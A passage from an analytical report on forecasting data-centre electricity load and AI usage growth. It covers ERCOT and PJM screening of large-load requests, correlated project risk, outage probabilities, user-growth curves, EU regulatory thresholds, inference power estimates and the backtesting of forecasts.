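Using the requests directly can also produce a false alarm about capacity. When ERCOT's December 2024 capacity report included the officer-letter loads, the reserve margin for summer 2026 was −6.2% in the hour when load is highest relative to wind and solar output, implying that the state would run short of power within two years. ERCOT then asked its regulator to excuse it from using the higher forecast, S&P Global reported in June 2025.

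The right adjustment also depends on the forecast's purpose. To forecast its fee income, ERCOT assumes a 365-day delay and counts only 20% of officer-letter load, because it would run short of money if load fell below the forecast. The 1,000 MW data centre with an officer letter then counts as 100 MW.

According to ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), new submissions from utilities implied a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT believed this was "higher than expected future load growth" and proposed two possible corrections to its regulator. The first was to use an updated historical rate, based on computing loads that were due to connect by March 2026. The second, which ERCOT preferred, was to count only the loads that qualify in "Batch Zero", its first group assessment of large projects. Because the Batch Zero results were not due until mid-August,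 the regulator let ERCOT skip its May capacity report, according to a monthly newsletter (ERCOT, 2026). For several months, planners in Texas had no current official forecast that they considered realistic.

### PJM's commitment criteria

PJM sorts requests by how firmly the customer has committed. Under PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025), a project due within three years counts only if the customer has a binding obligation to take service or the utility has committed to build the connection. A project due in three to eight years can count with weaker evidence, such as control of the site or a financial deposit. If the local utility gives no probability for such a project, PJM assumes 50%.

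*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how PJM applied the rules. PJM assumed that data centres use 70% of the capacity they request, unless the utility had better data, and that they take at least 36 months to reach full load. It generally counted no load before 2030 from projects without firm commitments, and halved their load from then on. PJM also removed some factories from the requests because its economic model already included industrial growth.

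PJM then compared its total with national projections from several consultancies. Its region had about 40% of US data centres in 2025, and the comparison supported growth of up to about 30 GW there by 2030. The uncommitted projects would have pushed PJM's total far above this estimate, so PJM reduced them further to fit.

The two operators would forecast quite different loads for the same 1,000 MW data centre once it is fully ramped up:

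| Evidence of commitment | ERCOT's 2025 rules | PJM's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 498 MW | 700 MW |
| Weaker evidence | 276 MW | up to 350 MW, from 2030 |

Stricter screening helped lower PJM's forecast of the 2028 peak by 4.4 GW, although weaker forecasts for the economy and electric vehicles also contributed. For 2027, PJM cut its forecast by about 4 GW, which reduced the expected capacity shortage from the 6.6 GW left by an auction the month before to about 2.6 GW, Utility Dive reports.

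Early evidence does not suggest that PJM's near-term forecasts are too high. In its accuracy report of May 2026, PJM (2026) compares its earlier forecast of large loads for July 2025 with meter data. In the four zones with both figures, large loads drew a total of 8.2 GW, against a forecast of 7.6 GW. Most of the difference came from the zone of the Virginia utility Dominion, where data centres drew 5.6 GW instead of the expected 5.0 GW. The forecast covered only a few months ahead, when most of the sites were already running, so this comparison can't validate the 50% assumption for projects in the 2030s.

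### The effect of charging for a place in the queue

A utility can also learn which projects are serious by making developers pay. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to create a tariff for data centres (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* now requires new sites of 25 MW or more to pay for a load study. Customers who go ahead must pay a minimum monthly bill, based on their contract or previous usage, and a fee if they leave early.

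Before AEP Ohio's tariff, 50 customers had asked for 30 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Developers then paid for studies of 13.0 GW across 36 sites. After seeing the utility's plans and prices, they signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to an AEP Ohio letter to the regulator quoted in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. The load fell by 57% at each step, first when developers had to pay for studies and again when they had to sign contracts.

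Critics of the utility think the 30 GW was inflated from the start, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If so, the fall mainly shows how unreliable a queue is when it is free to join. Some of the missing projects may also have moved to other states, which would help AEP Ohio's forecast but wouldn't reduce national demand.

The 5.6 GW is still contracted load rather than a forecast of the peak. At PJM's 70% rate, it would come to about 4 GW. AEP Ohio had also signed 12.2 GW before the tariff, under contracts that are exempt for now. The total, 17.8 GW, is well above the utility's typical peak of about 10.5 GW, so even a strict screen leaves a very large increase to plan for.

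AEP, the parent company, distinguishes two types of contract. Letters of agreement cover only the cost of connecting a site, while service agreements usually oblige the customer to buy a minimum amount of energy for several years. A developer can abandon a project under a letter of agreement at much lower cost, so a forecaster should give such projects a lower chance of completion.

### Ten projects and 6 GW of headroom

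The conversion gives an average, but a planner also needs to know the probability that load exceeds capacity. Suppose ten projects would each draw 1 GW at the system peak, each has a 40% chance of completion, and the region has 6 GW of headroom. The expected load is 4 GW, which leaves 2 GW to spare. Load exceeds capacity only if developers complete seven or more projects.

If the projects are independent, the number completed follows the binomial distribution:

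P(k projects) = (10 choose k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10 − k)

Adding the terms from seven to ten gives 4.2% + 1.1% + 0.2% + 0.01%, or about 5%.

If the AI industry is equally likely to have a boom or a slump, and each project has a 60% chance of completion in a boom and 20% in a slump, every project still has a 40% chance overall. But the chance of completing seven or more is 38% in a boom and almost zero in a slump, so the overall chance is 19%. The table also includes a case with a wider gap, with chances of 70% and 10%, and an extreme case in which developers complete every project or none. In the extreme case, the chance of a boom is 40% instead of 50%, which keeps each project's overall chance at 40%.

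| Chance of each project in a boom / slump | Correlation between projects | More than 6 GW | 2 GW or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% | 0 | 5% | 17% |
| 60% / 20% | 0.17 | 19% | 35% |
| 70% / 10% | 0.38 | 32% | 47% |
| 100% / 0%, with a 40% chance of a boom | 1 | 40% | 60% |

Even a modest correlation nearly quadruples the risk of running out of capacity and doubles the chance of very low load, in which case the utility has built for customers who never connect.

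The standard deviation of the total shows why a larger number of projects doesn't solve the problem. For n projects of equal size s, each with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between any two, it is

standard deviation = s × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 100 independent projects of 100 MW each, the standard deviation is only 0.5 GW and the chance of exceeding 6 GW is about 1 in 55,000. If each project's chance is instead 60% or 20%, depending on the state of the industry, the chance of exceeding 6 GW is 23%, slightly more than with ten projects. Dividing the load among many projects reduces the uncertainty from individual projects but not the uncertainty from industry conditions that affect them all.

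Correlation between data-centre projects is the right default assumption because a small number of AI companies will use much of the space, and those companies raise money from the same investors and buy chips from the same suppliers. If demand for AI disappoints, many projects will be cancelled at once. Georgia Power's list of projects shows such clustering. According to Utility Dive, 14.3 GW left the list in the third quarter of 2025, about five times as much as in the first quarter of 2026. A change in the utility's rules or the exit of a few very large projects could also explain one quarter's total, so the figures don't give a precise correlation.

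A slump is much less likely to stop projects already under construction, because a developer that has spent billions on a half-finished site will usually complete it. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that PJM expects stress on its grid may increase through 2031 even in "an AI downside scenario", because so many data centres are already being built. A forecaster can therefore give these projects a high chance of completion in both a boom and a slump, and mainly adjust the rest, raising their chances together in a boom and lowering them together in a slump. Among duplicate applications, one project going ahead should instead rule out the others, because a developer that builds at one site drops its requests for the alternatives.

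If the 70% utilisation rate applies to the example, each completed project draws 0.7 GW instead of 1 GW, and it takes nine projects to exceed 6 GW. The chance of exceeding 6 GW falls to 0.2% if the projects are independent and to 2% with the 60% and 20% chances. A planner who is unsure whether the 1 GW figures are requests or expected peaks can misjudge the risk by a factor of eight or more.

### Three routes to a national figure

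Forecasters can check local forecasts against a national total, since a developer can't build the same data centre in two states. They can get that total by adding up utility forecasts, tracking construction projects, or estimating how many AI chips manufacturers will deliver.

Utility forecasts suggest that national peak load from all uses could grow by 166 GW by 2030. RMI describes 166 GW as the level of peak load, but it must be the growth, because PJM alone expects a peak of about 156 GW in 2026. Growth also fits RMI's comparison with adding New York City's peak 15 times over. RMI cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that utilities may have overstated data-centre growth by 25 GW. Removing that would leave total growth of about 141 GW.

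The research firm BloombergNEF tracks individual projects. Its base case, as summarised by Utility Dive, includes the developments it considers likely and puts US data-centre demand at 118 GW in 2030. A second scenario, based on expected AI chip deliveries, is 42 GW higher, at about 160 GW.

| Source | Data-centre demand in 2030 | Growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, likely projects | 118 GW | 71 GW |
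| PJM's regional figure of 30 GW, scaled to the country | | 75 GW |
| BloombergNEF, chip deliveries | 160 GW | 113 GW |
| Bank of America | | about 125 GW over five years |
| S&P | more than 180 GW | more than 133 GW |

The growth figures use BloombergNEF's estimate of 47 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025. PJM's figure is 30 GW divided by its 40% share of the country's data centres, and would be lower if that share rises, as Mooney suggests it may. PJM's figure is not fully independent of the others, because PJM consulted some of the same analysts, including BloombergNEF.

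RMI reports that analyses based on chip supply tend to find utility forecasts too high, but BloombergNEF's chip scenario is well above its project scenario. A rough calculation shows how both can happen. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the facility's power, 71 GW would power about 51 million H100s. If the installed chips do three times as much computing per watt (an illustrative figure), 71 GW would provide as much computing as about 150 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world was operating the equivalent of about 16 million at the end of 2025.

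If half of all new chips go to the United States, the world's total stock of chips has to grow about 1.8x a year to fill 71 GW by 2030. The stock tripled in 2025, and at the 2.5x growth rate of recent chip sales it would reach about 1.6 billion H100 equivalents by 2030. Chip supply would therefore limit the base case only if growth slowed sharply. The calculation treats all new data-centre load as AI, so it somewhat overstates the number of chips needed.

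Buildings and grid connections are more likely than chips to be the constraint. In May 2026, more than 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction, according to a JP Morgan analysis cited by RMI. Chips without a powered building don't add to grid load. The lower of the project and chip scenarios is therefore the better starting point for a grid forecast, just as served load is the smaller of demand and capacity.

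Forecasting from project lists has its own bias, because it omits projects that developers have not yet announced. BloombergNEF's latest base case for 2030 is 52% higher than the one it published the previous December, which implies that the earlier figure was about 78 GW. The December outlook also underestimated capacity at the end of 2025, which turned out to be 16% higher nationally and 20% higher in Texas (8.9 GW instead of 7.4 GW). Assuming steady growth from BloombergNEF's 2025 figures, capacity would reach 100 GW at the end of 2032 under the old outlook and in early 2030 under the new one, almost three years sooner.

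These totals also mix two measures of load, because BloombergNEF counts installed capacity while utilities forecast peak demand. If data centres draw 70% of installed capacity at the peak, BloombergNEF's 71 GW of growth would add about 50 GW to peak demand. The two measures already differ in PJM, where BloombergNEF puts data-centre demand at about 16 GW at the end of 2025, roughly twice the 8.2 GW in PJM's meter data for July. However, the meter data cover only some zones and leave out some older sites.

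### How a shortage of capacity becomes outage risk

PJM buys capacity in advance by paying power stations to be available in a future year. In its July 2026 auction for the year starting in June 2028, it secured 149,182 MW, which was 6,831 MW (4.4%) short of its requirement. PJM (2026) still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%. For the previous auction, which also fell short, PJM (2025) put the margin needed to meet the one-in-ten-years standard at 20%.

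Supply is growing slowly. The capacity that cleared the auction rose by 3,733 MW, but only 525 MW came from new power stations and upgrades. Much of the rest came from a higher rating for existing gas plants and from plants that had stayed out of the previous auction. Cleared capacity can therefore rise without any new construction. Generation queues also have a materialisation rate, the share of projects that get built. Projects totalling 51 GW have signed agreements to connect to PJM's grid, but permitting and supply problems have delayed or stopped many of them, according to Power Magazine.

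A shortage in the auction would leave PJM with smaller reserves. That wouldn't make an outage certain, but the risk of one rises much faster than load.

Suppose a region has 20 high-risk days a year. On each, the gap between available capacity and peak load follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 GW. If the average gap is 12.9 GW, the chance of a shortage on each of those days is 0.5%, and the region meets the standard of 0.1 days a year. Adding constant load reduces the average gap by the same amount.

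| Load added without new capacity | Expected shortage days a year | Average shortage on those days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.6 GW |
| 3 GW | 0.5 | 1.9 GW |
| 6 GW | 1.7 | 2.3 GW |
| 9 GW | 4.4 | 2.9 GW |
| 12 GW | 8.6 | 3.7 GW |

The first 3 GW add less than half a day of shortages, while the step from 9 to 12 GW adds more than four days. The shortages also get deeper, so the power customers lose rises faster than the number of days. If there is an even chance of adding nothing or 12 GW, the expected number of shortage days is 4.4, compared with 1.7 if 6 GW is certain. Correlation between projects therefore increases outage risk even when it leaves expected load unchanged, and a planner who knows only the average load will underestimate that risk.

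A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator reached a more alarming result for PJM. Its worst case has shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the planning standard, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*. In the illustrative region, about 15 GW of extra load would produce 13 such days, so shortages this frequent don't require an absurd amount of demand.

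The study's headline result of 13 days assumes that data-centre load keeps growing, and it is the worst case modelled, not a central forecast for 2030. Comparing it with another study's result would require matching the amount of new load, the power stations that open and close, and any demand that the operator can cut. In the illustration, a 3 GW difference in any of these can change the number of days by a factor of two to five. The load figures themselves are uncertain. Pennsylvania PUC (2026) reports that large-load requests from utilities are the largest factor in the same state's forecast of rising demand.

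### On-site generation and agreed curtailment

The part of a data centre's demand that matters for capacity planning is

firm grid load = data-centre demand − dependable on-site generation − load the operator may cut

Suppose a site uses 1,000 MW, has 400 MW of fuel cells and has agreed to reduce its use by 300 MW in an emergency. The grid normally supplies 600 MW, but planners need firm capacity for only 300 MW. If the fuel cells fail during the emergency, the site has to cut a further 400 MW or draw power that planners have not reserved for it. Planners should therefore count on-site generation only to the extent that it is likely to be running in the hours of greatest risk.

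WYSU (2025) reports that AEP Ohio arranged on-site fuel cells as interim power for Amazon Web Services and the data-centre company Cologix because it expected new transmission lines to take seven to ten years. The computing can start before the lines are ready, and until then the meter at the grid connection records only part of the sites' demand. When the lines open, a site may move to the grid, and its grid load would then jump without any growth in computing. The Amazon contract lasts six years and the Cologix contract 15, which gives a forecaster some idea of when that could happen.

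In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to offer new services to data centres beside power stations. One is a non-firm service, available only when the grid has spare transmission capacity and no emergency. PJM does not have to include load on this service when it plans how much generation the region needs, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. FERC largely upheld its findings in 2026, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2026).

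In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a broader rule for new sites of 50 MW or more that enter service after 1 June 2027 (PJM, 2026). Customers could either bring enough new generating capacity to cover their load or accept cuts when supplies run short. PJM would cut the uncovered load before using its existing emergency programmes, and would pay eligible customers for the reductions. The cuts would not be routine, and PJM might not need them every summer.

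Under such a rule, new data centres would have to cut their use first in any shortage. In the illustrative region with 9 GW of added load, the average shortage is 2.9 GW, so a grid operator that could cut all 9 GW would almost always avoid disconnecting anyone else. The region would still have 4.4 shortage days, but they would be days when some data centres use less power.

The proposal would also change what a reported shortage means. From the year starting in June 2029, PJM would exclude uncovered new large loads from the demand that its capacity auctions try to meet, so the reported shortage could shrink while data-centre demand keeps rising. To compare later auctions with the 6.8 GW shortage of July 2026, forecasters would need to add the excluded load back.

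## Forecasting users and inference demand

After training a model, developers may serve it to customers for a year or more. Demand for this work, called inference, depends on how many people use AI and how much each of them uses. A service can't have more users than there are people able to reach it, but use per person has no known limit. One person can start dozens of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and leave them running all night.

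### The user series

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to keynote figures recorded in a live blog (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the latest figure, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", as of 29 September 2026. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October 2025 (Google, *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025*, 2025) and passed 1 billion a year later (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

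The ChatGPT and Gemini figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts weekly users and the other counts monthly users, including people who open the app once and don't return for weeks. If a service's weekly users are, for example, 70% of its monthly users, switching from the weekly to the monthly count raises the total by 43%. At growth of 1.5x a year, that equals almost eleven months of real growth. Adding the two companies' figures would also count many people twice.

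The last point in OpenAI's series may use a different definition from the earlier ones. The word "collective" suggests a count across all the company's products, but Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT alone. The difference is small here, because Sina puts the weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming, at over 35 million, or about 3% of the total.

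### Fitting a ceiling to three points

A forecaster fitting a logistic curve has to state how many people could use ChatGPT. Four billion is a reasonable illustration, since it excludes children, people without internet access and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. The table compares several curves fitted to the three ChatGPT figures, dating the first to November 2023, when OpenAI held that year's conference. All values are in billions of weekly users.

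| Curve | October 2025 (reported: 0.8) | September 2026 (reported: 1.2) | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2.4x a year | 0.60 | 1.44 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 4 billion | 0.64 | 1.35 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 2 billion | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Logistic, ceiling chosen by the fit (1.42 billion) | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.40 |

The exponential misses the recent figures by 20% or more, and by 2028 it projects about as many users as there are people. The three points are therefore enough to reject a constant growth rate, but they do little to constrain the ceiling. The last curve fits them perfectly only because it has three adjustable parameters.

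The same fit made two months earlier would have put the ceiling too low. Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users in late July 2026. With 1 billion as the third point, the fitted ceiling is 1.09 billion, below OpenAI's September figure.

The slowdown before July also had causes other than a shortage of potential users. OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT was on track to do so, having grown from 500 million users at the end of March 2025 to 800 million in early October, according to Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800m weekly active users* (2025). Growth then slowed after users reacted badly to GPT-5 and competitors gained ground, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT*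 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT's 700 million users in July 2025 were only around 10% of the world's adults. Fitting a logistic curve attributes any slowdown to the ceiling on users, whatever the real cause.

The two latest points alone give growth of about 1.5x a year. An exponential through them reaches 1.8 billion in September 2027, and a logistic with a ceiling of 4 billion reaches 1.7 billion. By September 2030, the exponential reaches 6.3 billion and the logistic 3.2 billion. The choice between these two curves therefore matters only for thresholds several years away.

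### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI publishes a six-month average for ChatGPT's search features. The table's first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* (2025), and the third from Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The fourth comes from The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

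| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.25 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.92 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

If growth was steady between the second and third figures, the six-month average passed 45 million users in mid-April 2025. The monthly count probably passed that level about two and a half months earlier, because a six-month average lags behind the latest month when the number of users is growing rapidly.

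In April 2025, extrapolating the growth between the first two figures would have put the threshold crossing around 10 April, less than a week from the interpolated date. The same extrapolation gives 198 million users for September 2025, but the actual figure was 120 million. The error in the growth rate barely affected the crossing date because the service was already close to the threshold.

OpenAI published its first figure above the threshold in October 2025, and the European Commission confirmed that it was assessing ChatGPT. Classifying the service was difficult because the threshold applies to search engines, and ChatGPT composes answers instead of listing links. The Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT has four months to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox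 Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Its duties, which include assessing risks to minors and elections, begin nearly 21 months after ChatGPT crossed the threshold.

About six of those months passed before OpenAI published a figure above the threshold, and another ten before the designation. The last four are for compliance. A forecast of when duties begin needs a separate estimate for each delay. Extrapolating user numbers would not have helped predict the delay before designation, which will probably be shorter for the next chatbot because the Commission has now decided that a chatbot can be a search engine.

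### The AI Act's count of business users

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, and the model's reach is one of the criteria it considers. Annex XIII of the Act presumes a high impact from reach once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Meeting this number doesn't by itself place the model under the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

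OpenAI's products reach 2.5 million businesses worldwide, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. If 0.4% of them, or 10,000, are registered users in the EU, any model that OpenAI offers to all its business customers meets the criterion on its release date. The forecast for a company of this size therefore depends on when it releases the model, not on user growth. A small developer may take years to register 10,000 customers. The criterion counts registrations, so it includes customers who sign up and never return, whom a series of active users would leave out.

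### From users to electricity

A forecaster can split the power needed for inference into four parts:

inference power = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

If the second part is tasks per day, dividing the result by 86,400 seconds gives average power in watts.

Chatterji and colleagues count 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users, or about four per user per day. Agents use far more tokens than chat. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and estimates that this included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At 1,000 output tokens per message, each employee used about as many output tokens as 250 average ChatGPT users.

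Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If the rack and its cooling draw 140 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), each output token takes 0.35 joules. Agents often work with much longer inputs, such as the files of a software project, and longer inputs slow the chips down. Epoch's throughput estimates imply that an output token takes about 3 times as much energy with 25,000 tokens of input and 40 times as much with 128,000.

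The next table applies these figures to OpenAI's reported users, with every user of ChatGPT Work and Codex making 1,000 requests a day, the rate at Meta. That rate is certainly too high for most of them.

| | Chat | Agents, 25,000 input tokens | Agents, 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | 35 million | 35 million |
| Tasks per user per day | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Output tokens per task | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
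| Energy per output token | 0.35 J | 1.2 J | 14 J |
| Average power | 19 MW | 490 MW | 5.7 GW |

The 35 million agent users need at least 25 times as much power as the 1.2 billion people who chat. The last column can't describe actual use in 2025, because OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of only 1.9 GW at the end of that year. All three results assume fully used chips and a model that is probably smaller than OpenAI's best, so the same use would take more power in practice.

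### Which part is growing

So far, new users have driven much of the growth in chatbot use. In the household panel studied in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), ChatGPT sessions tripled between October 2024 and July 2025, after adjusting for panel size. This was the product of a 2.3x increase in the share of households using ChatGPT and a 1.3x increase in sessions per user household.

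Usage per person can keep rising after new users stop arriving. People send 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Tokens per task can rise much further as people switch from chat to agents. Agentic work already accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

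Software developers' token use has also grown much faster than the number of users. Google's token processing for customers who connect directly to its models grew about 4.5x in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to nearly 32 billion. The number of Gemini app users grew only 1.5x in the same period. OpenAI's equivalent traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to more than 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*. At that rate, it would grow almost 7x in a year.

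As an illustration, suppose users grow 1.5x a year, tasks per user 1.5x and tokens per task 3x, while energy per token falls by 60% a year. Power demand then grows 2.7x a year and closes a tenfold gap in 2.3 years. If the number of users stops growing, power demand still grows 1.8x a year and closes the gap in 3.9 years, whereas a forecast that assumed power demand levels off with users would show no growth.

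### Epoch's compute crunch

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the demand for tokens with the number that existing chips could generate. To estimate supply, it modelled Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with public weights, running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. For each stage of answering a request, it calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data in and out of memory. Calibrating the results against 111 benchmark runs then cut the estimated speed of a rack by more than a third.

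At the end of 2025, these chips could have generated 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for typical agent requests, or 500 million for the longest ones. Epoch expects this capacity to grow 3.4x a year. It estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. For the upper figure, it assumes that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily each use as much as some Apple engineers are allowed to. Google's token traffic has been growing about 10x a year, as has the estimated traffic across all providers.

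With demand of 4 billion and capacity of 20 billion, the formula for a moving limit gives ln 5 / (ln 10 − ln 3.4), or 1.5 years, until demand reaches capacity. If all requests were of the longest kind, demand would already be eight times capacity. With the lowest demand and only short requests, demand would take more than four years to reach capacity. A shortage is therefore likely if these growth rates continue, but its date depends mostly on the length of requests.

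Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI first estimated. In November 2026, Epoch found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6x in a year, although the chips' computing power had grown only 2.6x. If supply grows 4.6x a year, the first of these crossings would come in 2.1 years instead of 1.5.

Epoch acknowledges that its measures of demand are imperfect, because they mix tokens from large and small models and some providers changed their prices during the period. Traffic also can't keep growing 10x a year on chips whose capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4x a year unless companies have spare chips or each token takes less computation. Epoch suggests that smaller and more efficient models have made much of the growth possible. A tenfold rise in tokens therefore doesn't mean a tenfold rise in demand for the largest models or for electricity.

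### Demand hidden by limited supply

Companies can report only the tokens they serve, so when chips are short, usage data measure supply rather than demand. The same is true of electricity usage data during power shortages.

Suppose demand at current prices starts at half of capacity, and demand grows 10x a year while capacity grows 3.4x, which are Epoch's rates.

| Year | Demand | Capacity | Tokens served |
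|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 500 | 340 | 340 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,156 | 1,156 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 3,930 | 3,930 |

The shortage makes customers appear to be losing interest, because use grows 6.8x in the first year but only 3.4x in the second. A logistic curve fitted to the first three values of tokens served levels off at about 1,700, less than half of what companies serve a year later. An exponential fitted to years 1 to 3 correctly predicts future use while the shortage lasts, but by year 3 demand is almost 13 times use. In reality, prices would rise and some of that demand would disappear, so forecasters have to state what price they assume when they estimate unmet demand.

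There were signs of such a shortage in 2026. Anthropic made its customers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of Codex surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%. Alphabet said in July that demand still exceeded its investment, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* (2026).

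The shortage did not affect every model equally. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% but left its largest, Sol, at the same price. That fits Epoch's expectation that ordinary users will move to smaller models while the largest become scarce. Supply is not always the constraint, however. *OpenAI’s 2026 ‘focus’ is ‘practical adoption’* (Peters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief wrote in January that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

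A forecaster can record quotas, waiting lists and price changes beside each usage figure, and treat use during a shortage as a lower bound on demand, to avoid mistaking the shortage for saturation when fitting a curve. User counts need this correction less, because a company short of chips can give each user fewer tokens without turning anyone away. When demand is unmet, a new data centre will probably fill as fast as its owner can install chips, so a grid planner can predict its load better from the construction schedule than from past token use.

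## Testing the method against past forecasts

A forecaster can try a method on past years, when the outcome is already known, before relying on it to predict a crossing. The usual procedure, a *rolling backtest*, has four steps:

1. Cut the series at a past date and set aside everything after it.
2. Fit the curve and its interval to the data that remain.
3. Forecast the years that follow.
4. Compare the forecast with what happened, then move the cut forward a year and repeat.

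The illustrative region's data centres drew 2.0, 2.7, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.7 GW in five successive years, and we assume they drew 5.9 GW in the sixth. The table shows a test of two simple forecasting methods. One multiplies the latest load by the average growth factor so far, and the other adds the average yearly gain so far to it.

| Years of data used | Year forecast | Actual load | Constant growth factor | Constant yearly gain |
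|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4th | 4.0 GW | 3.9 GW | 3.7 GW |
| 4 | 5th | 4.7 GW | 5.0 GW | 4.7 GW |
| 5 | 6th | 5.9 GW | 5.8 GW | 5.4 GW |
| 3 | 6th | 5.9 GW | 6.0 GW | 4.8 GW |

Both methods look acceptable one year ahead, but the constant-gain forecast is almost a fifth too low three years ahead, as the last row shows. A test of one-year forecasts is of little use to someone planning a power line that takes five years to build.

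The test is fair only if the forecaster uses the figures available at each cutoff date, because later revisions include information that was not known then. The forecaster also has to choose the curve using only those figures. Someone who tries six curves on the whole series and then backtests the best one will make the method look more accurate than it is, as will anyone who, like Kumar and Manning, tests it on years already used in the fit.

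A forecaster can test a method for predicting crossing dates on levels the series has already passed. For example, a method meant to predict when the series will reach 10^27 FLOP should give reasonable dates for 10^24 and 10^25 using only data from before each crossing.

### Scoring the forecasts

*Bias* is the average signed error. For quantities that grow by percentages, it is best to average ln(forecast / actual), so that a forecast of twice the outcome and one of half the outcome cancel. In the one-year tests above, forecasts with a constant growth factor have a bias of about +1%, and those with a constant gain have a bias of −6%.

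*Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval, which should be about 90% for a 90% interval. Coverage alone is easy to satisfy with a very wide interval. *Pinball loss* also penalises width. If q is the forecast for the quantile τ (the value that the outcome should stay below with probability τ) and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

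Suppose a planner puts the 95th percentile of next year's load at 6.5 GW. If the load turns out to be 5.9 GW, the loss is 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03. If it is 7.1 GW, the loss is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, because the load was supposed to exceed the forecast only one time in 20. A planner who sets the 95th percentile at 20 GW to be safe loses about 0.7 when the load is 5.9 GW, more than in either case above. The forecaster averages the loss over several quantiles and all the test dates, and a lower average is better. For training compute, the forecaster applies the same formula to logarithms.

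### What a short record can establish

With six independent outcomes, coverage is weak evidence of whether an interval is right. The table compares a true 90% interval with one that is labeled 90% but contains only 70% of outcomes.

| Outcomes inside the interval | Chance with a true 90% interval | Chance if it is really 70% |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 12% |
| Five | 35% | 30% |
| Four or fewer | 11% | 58% |

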